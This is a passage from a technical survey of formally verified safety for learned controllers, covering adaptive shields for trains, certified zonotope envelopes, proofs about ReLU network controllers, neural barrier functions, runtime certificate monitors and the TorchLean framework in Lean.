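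In one example, a train must stop before a given point on a track of unknown slope. At position x, the slope adds an acceleration f(x) to whatever the driver commands. The shield relies on f never exceeding F and changing by at most k per metre. Take a train at 20 metres per second that can brake at B = 1 m/s² on level track, with F = 0.5. In the worst case it slows at 0.5 m/s² and needs 400 metres to stop. Suppose k = 0.0005 and measurements show that f is at most 0.1 at the train's current position. Over the next 400 metres f can rise by at most 0.2, so the train slows at 0.7 m/s² or more and can stop within 286 metres. As the train moves at speed v, the shield raises its bound on f at the rate kv, so the bound remains valid between measurements.

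Measurements are noisy, so no bound is certain. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a single measurement needs a margin of 5.6σ to limit the chance of error to one in 100 million. Averaging 25 measurements reduces the margin to 1.1σ, but some of them come from farther back on the track, where f may have been different. A learned policy decides how many measurements to combine and how much of a fixed total probability of failure to allocate to each new bound.

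That policy must not see the measured values. If it could keep only the favourable readings, the bounds would fail more often than the statistics imply. For a similar reason, the shield never uses the same measurement in two control cycles. Under these rules, a run that starts safely stays safe with probability at least one minus the budget. This guarantee requires proofs that each rule for updating a bound is sound, that the invariant holds, and that at least one action is permitted at every decision.

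The experiments compared the adaptive shield with a fixed version and with no shield. The figures are averages over three training runs, and a higher return is better.

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield | Crashes in training, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, low noise | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
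| Train on varied tracks, high noise | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Agents with either shield never crashed during or after training. The adaptive shield recovered most of the performance that the fixed one lost, except on the single hill, where it recovered about half. The robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. The aircraft learned to find out whether the intruder was following the standard avoidance rules, and to manoeuvre less sharply if it was.

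The absence of crashes is good evidence that the software works but little evidence about real trains, because the simulated worlds were designed to satisfy the shield's assumptions. Shielding took at most 15% of training time, and 27 of the 32 proof obligations needed little or no human help. An experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

A smaller example in the same article shows why the obligations matter. The train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown. The printed test multiplies every command u by the upper bound on θ, which is cautious for acceleration but overestimates the effect of braking. Suppose θ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, φ = 0, and the strongest braking command is u = −5. At 20 metres per second and 80 metres from the limit, only full braking is guaranteed to stop the train in time. The test still accepts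 u = −2 for the next 0.1 seconds, and if θ is 0.5, the train overshoots by about 1.2 metres. The invariant obligation is false for this controller, so a sound prover could not prove it. The experiments use a different shield, which allows only full braking or full acceleration.

### An envelope from a numerical tool

In these examples, a person designed the envelope. For systems with more variables, numerical tools can compute one, but their results need an independent check. In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) use such a tool to compute a candidate envelope and then certify it in dL.

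The envelope is a set E of pairs (x, u), where u is a control permitted in state x. The tool chooses E so that if u is held constant for one sampling period, the state stays in the safe region throughout and the state reached at the end also has a permitted control. By induction, the system can continue safely forever.

The tool represents E as a zonotope with centre c and generator vectors g₁, …, gₚ, which is the set of all points c + λ₁g₁ + … + λₚgₚ with every λ between −1 and 1. With two generators in the plane, the zonotope is a parallelogram. To prove the first condition, one encloses all motions in a polynomial with a proved error bound, encloses that in another zonotope and shows that this zonotope lies inside the safe region. The second condition similarly requires one zonotope to lie inside another.

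The envelopes usually involve ten to twenty generators, far too many for quantifier elimination. A numerical solver can instead supply a witness of containment, which expresses the inner zonotope's centre and generators in terms of the outer one's. For example, the interval 0.1 ± 0.5 lies inside 0 ± 1 because 0.1 + 0.5 ≤ 1. Hellwig and colleagues proved a version of this containment test that allows a small tolerance, so a rounded witness is enough and KeYmaera X only has to check exact arithmetic on fractions.

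They applied the method to a 1-kilogram mass pushed along a line and to a two-variable model of a jet engine. Neither proof is complete yet, because in both cases they checked the final containment by looking at a plot, although they note that their theorem could be used to prove it formally.

A more serious gap is that the equations in the dL model contain no disturbances. The tool computed the mass's envelope for disturbances that can shift its position by up to a centimetre in one 0.1-second sampling period, but the proved error bound on the position is about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. The certificate therefore applies only to an undisturbed mass.

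The printed rule for closed-loop safety also fails to require that the starting state belong to the envelope. Suppose x′ = u, the safe region is |x| ≤ 1 and E contains only the pair (0, 0). Both conditions on E hold, but the rule would declare a start at x = 5 safe. One repair is to require that every starting state have a permitted control and to choose the first control from those permitted.

With this method, a poor candidate makes the enclosure larger but does not make the proof unsound. For the jet engine, the printed polynomial has the wrong sign in its quadratic term, but the error bound is wide enough to cover the difference. Qian and Platzer's 2026 reachability proofs, described earlier, develop this approach further.

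### Where there is no model to prove against

A safety envelope guarantees safety only if its equations match the system's real behaviour. If ice reduces a car's braking from 5 to 2 m/s², the car needs 100 metres to stop from 20 m/s instead of 40. The original shield would still let it accelerate when it was 43 metres from the line. If it started to brake at 40 metres, a model monitor would detect within a tenth of a second that it was slowing too little, but the car could no longer stop in time and would cross the line at about 15 m/s.

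Always designing for ice avoids this, but then the car must start braking 100 metres from every line, even on a dry road. Adaptive shields let it brake later only where it can measure the road's grip in time and the designer has correctly bounded how quickly the grip can change.

Other AI systems affect things that no known differential equation describes. When a language model gives medical or financial advice, for example, the harm depends on what the reader believes, does next and tells others, and no short formula separates harmful outcomes from acceptable ones. A program can still block certain words or forbid certain actions, and one can prove that it does, but the proof does not cover the effects of the advice.

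This is the main dispute about "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They call for a world model that describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. For the braking car, these are its equations of motion, the claim x ≤ m and KeYmaera X. Andrew Dickson objected the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs are about symbols rather than the world, and that sufficiently detailed models of things like the human body will not be available soon. The proposal allows for uncertain models and probabilistic guarantees, and the adaptive shields show that both can work when the unknown is the slope of a track, because someone could state in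 advance how steep the track can be and how quickly its slope can change. Nobody has comparable bounds for the effects of advice on people, so on present evidence Dickson's objection holds for general-purpose AI but not for trains and cars.

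## Proofs about neural-network controllers themselves

A shield replaces a neural network's action whenever that action is unsafe. The alternative is to prove in advance that the network never outputs an unsafe action. The car then doesn't have to run a shield, and no sudden intervention disturbs a controller trained to drive smoothly. But the proof depends on the network's weights, so anyone who retrains the network has to repeat it.

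Such a proof has three parts. Suppose a network sets the acceleration of the car approaching a stop line. The first part shows that the network's acceleration lies in a stated range for every state in some region. The second shows that accelerations in that range satisfy the certificate's conditions, for example that they preserve the stopping condition v² ≤ 2b(m − x) until the next decision. The third proves that these conditions keep every trajectory safe. In the cases below, no kernel checked all three parts for a trained network.

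### One neuron between straight lines

Many networks consist of weighted sums and the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Where no neuron's input changes sign, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But each neuron whose input can have either sign may double the number of cases, so checking them one by one soon becomes infeasible.

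Linear bound propagation avoids the cases by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines. If a neuron's input x lies between −1 and 3, its output satisfies

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ ¾(x + 1)

for any α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the endpoints of the graph, (−1, 0) and (3, 3).

Let this neuron control the unstable system x′ = x + u through u = −1.5·ReLU(x). Can x grow while it is between −1 and 3? Plain interval arithmetic treats x and u as unrelated. Since x is between −1 and 3 and u between −4.5 and 0, it places x′ between −5.5 and 3, which settles nothing. The lines keep track of how u depends on x:

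−(x + 9)/8 ≤ x′ ≤ (1 − 1.5α)x

With α = 2/3 the right side is zero, so x′ lies between −1.5 and 0 and x cannot grow. Setting α = 0 would give only x′ ≤ 3, and α = 1 would give only x′ ≤ 0.5, so neither would prove that x cannot grow.

These bounds happen to be exact. In a deep network the errors add up from layer to layer, so verifiers split the region into smaller pieces. Here, a split at x = 0 would eliminate the error, since the neuron is linear on each side.

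### From a dL proof to a question about the network

One way to verify a machine controlled by a neural network is to compute, step by step, all the states that the network and the physics together can reach. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug delivery, notes that the approximation errors compound with every step, so tools that use this method give guarantees only for a limited time. That is not enough for a cruise control system, which has to be safe however long the trip is.

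Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, found a way to get a guarantee for all time without analysing the network and the differential equation together. They start from a safety envelope that someone has already proved safe in dL. ModelPlex turns the envelope into an arithmetic condition on each decision, which a shield evaluates for the current state only. Teuber and colleagues instead prove the condition beforehand for every state that the loop invariant allows:

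invariant(state) → monitor(state, network's output)

In the last section's example, a car travelling at 20 m/s and 42.5 m from the line could safely accelerate at up to about 1.23 m/s². The formula requires the network to keep the acceleration within the corresponding limit in every state that satisfies the invariant. It doesn't constrain the network in other states, which the car never reaches. If the formula holds, every run of the car under the network is also a run that the envelope permits, so the dL guarantee applies to it.

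The condition contains terms such as v², but fast network verifiers accept only linear constraints. A second technique, Mosaic, therefore replaces the polynomials with linear approximations on small regions. For speeds between 19 and 20, for example, v² lies between 39v − 380.25 and 39v − 380. With b = 5, either line gives the stopping distance v²/(2b) to within 2.5 centimetres. If the verifier finds no violation of a stricter linear version, the original condition holds too. If it finds one, Mosaic uses exact reasoning to check whether the original condition is also violated. It then extends the answer to the surrounding region in which the network is linear, so it can in principle settle every such question about a ReLU network.

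Teuber and colleagues tried the method on cruise control, on steering under uncertainty and on a standard benchmark in which networks advise an aircraft to climb or descend to avoid another. They proved the networks safe for all time in some of the aircraft scenarios. In others the networks were unsafe, and the tool listed all the regions with counterexamples. Engineers can use this list to retrain a network or decide where a fallback controller has to take over.

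KeYmaera X's kernel can check the envelope's safety proof, which contains all the reasoning about motion. The bounds on the network come from a separate verifier, whose code must be trusted, and the theorem that connects these bounds to the safety proof is proved on paper.

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved for a dL model of highway driving that a car in a single lane, with traffic ahead or behind, never collides, even if its reaction time and braking force vary. They then compared the model with the simulator meant for training the network and found that the simulator did not match the written specification. After trying to repair the mismatch, they still found numerous counterexamples, which they took as signs of problems in the training environment.

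The method also needs an envelope to start from, and not every machine has one. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) sought a guarantee without a time limit for a drone modelled on a gliding seed, but judged the drone's aerodynamics too complex for KeYmaera X. Of the other tools available, CORA could not handle unlimited time and Marabou could not handle differential equations. The paper therefore replaced its goal with two simpler tasks, one that leaves out the overall dynamics and one that covers only a limited time.

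### Barrier functions that are networks

If nobody can write down an envelope, one can train a second network to serve as the certificate. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, check whether such a network B is valid. The state should remain where B ≥ 0, and that region must contain no unsafe state. In addition, every state in the region must have some permitted control with

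B′ ≥ −B.

B may then fall, but no faster than e^(−t), so a positive B stays positive.

This condition requires only that a suitable control exists. A particular controller might not choose it, so the proof covers a neural certificate but not a neural controller. Covering a controller as well would require proving that its outputs satisfy the inequality, or using B in a shield.

B′ is the gradient of the network multiplied by the right-hand side of the differential equation, so bounds on B alone are not enough. Vertovec and colleagues relax three things. They enclose each activation function and its derivative between straight lines. They replace the differential equation by a linear approximation with a bounded error. Finally, they replace each product pq by a linear bound. If p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) cannot be negative, and therefore

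pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀.

When p and q both range from 1 to 3, this gives 3 at the centre, where the true product is 4. When they range from 1.5 to 2.5, it gives 3.75, so halving the width of the box cuts the error to a quarter. The program divides the state space into triangles, or their counterparts in higher dimensions. If the bounds on a piece neither prove nor refute the condition, the program splits that piece along its longest edge and tries again.

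The tests covered six systems. Four had two variables each. The other two were a flying vehicle that must avoid an obstacle, with three variables, and a pole on a cart that must stay on its track, with four. The program completely verified all six barriers. For two of them it took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal needed 635 and 1,820 seconds for the same networks. For two more, dReal timed out and the program took 25 and 145 seconds, the latter for a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. There are no dReal times for the other two. The slowest run took 36 minutes and examined three million regions, which suggests that the number of variables will remain a problem even though larger networks have become manageable.

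No kernel checked any part of this. The bounds come from numerical code run on a graphics card, and the article describes no allowance for rounding errors. The linking theorem, as printed, also lacks a hypothesis, and it fails in much the same way as the weak barrier inequality in the first section. If x′ = 1 and B = −x², the region B ≥ 0 is the single point 0, where the condition holds, but the state leaves it immediately. Either allowing only starting states with B > 0 or requiring the gradient of B to be nonzero on the boundary would fix this. The problem is unlikely to arise with a trained network, but no one could have proved the theorem in a proof assistant without adding the missing hypothesis.

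A barrier can be useful even if it is valid on only part of the state space. In *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025) look for a region where a trained network provably works as a barrier. They consider networks with one hidden layer and discrete-time systems. They also add a condition that prevents the system from jumping between separate pieces of the region, because a discrete-time system could otherwise reach another, possibly unsafe, piece without crossing the space between them.

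### Checking the certificate during operation

Checking a neural certificate only where the machine is about to go takes less computation than checking it everywhere. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025), a monitor repeatedly computes a set that contains every state the machine could reach within a fixed time. If that set includes an unsafe state, the monitor verifies the barrier's conditions on the part of the boundary that the machine could reach, and triggers a fail-safe if they do not hold. This method requires the limits on the controller's outputs but not knowledge of how the controller works.

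Henzinger and colleagues tested this on a satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a decision every 0.1 seconds. Verifying the barrier in advance took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for one with four layers. For eight layers of 16 neurons, verification did not finish within two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second lookahead. For a faulty network with 16 layers, it raised the alarm in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 181 with a 20-second lookahead.

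Each positive verdict covers only the period the monitor looked ahead. If the machine is already close to the edge of the safe region, the fail-safe may activate too late. An alarm also does not prove that an accident would have followed, since the machine might never have reached the states where the certificate fails.

### Networks as Lean definitions

A verifier often analyses a slightly different network from the one that runs. Engineers export the trained network to another file format, and the verifier may treat the arithmetic as exact where the machine rounds. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, but adding 2 once gives 16,777,218, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order in which the processor adds the terms.

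*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a framework, TorchLean, that defines the network in Lean as a graph whose nodes are operations such as matrix multiplication and ReLU. Lean can evaluate the same graph with real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals. The type of every array includes its dimensions, so Lean rejects a program that combines arrays of incompatible shapes.

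Lean's built-in floating-point numbers are opaque to its kernel, so proofs about them need extra assumptions. TorchLean therefore adds two definitions of floating-point arithmetic. IEEE32Exec reproduces 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit, including infinities and signed zeros. FP32 performs each operation on real numbers and then rounds, which is more convenient in proofs. George and colleagues proved that the two agree for basic arithmetic as long as no overflow or invalid value occurs. It remains an assumption that a given processor behaves like IEEE32Exec.

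The main proved result about bounds is for interval arithmetic. If a network uses only supported operations and each input lies in its box, then the value at every node lies in the box computed for that node. Only some of the rules for linear bounds have proofs. For tighter bounds, TorchLean can import certificates from outside optimizers such as α,β-CROWN, which search for good slopes α and split the problem into cases. A Lean program recomputes each step from the certificate and rejects the certificate if the numbers do not match.

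On 30 problems about recognizing handwritten digits, intervals proved none, linear bounds computed in Lean proved 6, and an outside optimizer reported success on 13. George and colleagues count the optimizer's results as guarantees only once the Lean program has replayed them. For speed, the Lean program used built-in floating-point numbers in this test, so the kernel had checked theorems about the method but not the arithmetic of these runs.

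TorchLean's controller example starts with a program that trains a controller and a neural Lyapunov function V. Lean is then supposed to bound V and V′ on small boxes that cover a region, but the reported results do not get that far. From the same trained weights, a search for states that violate the conditions took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with IEEE32Exec. The searches returned 9 and 7 candidates out of 10 with positive loss, which normally marks a violation in searches of this kind. TorchLean also proposed an upper bound of about 0.187 on the loss over a small box. Because this bound is positive, it does not settle whether the box contains a violation. The example shows that the parts can run together, but it does not establish stability on any region.

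### Joining the bounds to a stability theorem

The article's theorem for controllers concludes that "the corresponding safety/stability property" holds, without saying what that means for trajectories. The Lyapunov theorem of Doll and Shames supplies the missing conclusion, and both developments are in Lean. To join them, someone would have to connect the following pieces:

| Hypothesis of the stability theorem | What TorchLean offers | What is missing |
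|---|---|---|
| a map Φ from times and states to states | the controller's graph as a function on real vectors, `evalVec` | a proof that x′ = f(x, u(x)) has a flow |
| V continuous, and zero only at the equilibrium | V as a graph, with lower bounds on boxes | strict positivity near the equilibrium |
| V never increases along Φ | a theorem that `backpropVec` computes the derivative of `evalVec` | the chain rule for V along Φ, and a proved bound on V′ |
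| a compact region that trajectories do not leave | a finite list of boxes | a region V ≤ c that lies inside the boxes |

The choice of activation function affects the first and third rows. ReLU has a corner at zero, so TorchLean's theorem about derivatives holds there only under extra conditions. Mathlib's lemma that extends solutions to all time also requires a continuously differentiable right-hand side, which a ReLU controller generally does not provide. Tanh is smooth, so it avoids both problems.

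The bound on V′ is harder to verify around the equilibrium itself. Take x′ = x − 2 tanh x with V = x², where −2 tanh x is the output of a one-neuron controller. On the box from −0.1 to 0.1, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of about 0.06 for V′ = 2x(x − 2 tanh x), although the true maximum is 0. The computed bound stays positive on smaller boxes around the origin. The article's sample checker requires V′ ≤ −ρ on boxes away from the equilibrium. For any ρ > 0, it cannot accept a box that contains the equilibrium, where V′ = 0, so it leaves a region around that point unverified, as dReal does in the section on LLM2Cert.

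Bounding a derivative would close this gap, as it did for dReal. The derivative of x − 2 tanh x is 2 tanh²x − 1, which lies between −1 and −0.98 on that box. By the mean value theorem, x′ = mx for some m in the same range, so V′ = 2mx² ≤ −1.96x². TorchLean can already compute such bounds for tanh networks, and uses them to check networks that approximate solutions of physical equations. But its summary of proved results does not list these bounds, so someone would probably have to prove them sound first.

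None of the missing lemmas looks deep, and a small tanh controller would be a reasonable first target. The theorem would still assume that the controller reacts continuously, whereas the envelopes of Teuber and colleagues allow for the time between decisions. Slow arithmetic may be the bigger obstacle. If trying ten candidate states takes 20 minutes with IEEE32Exec, bounding a network over thousands of boxes will need either much faster verified arithmetic or certificates that are quick to check.
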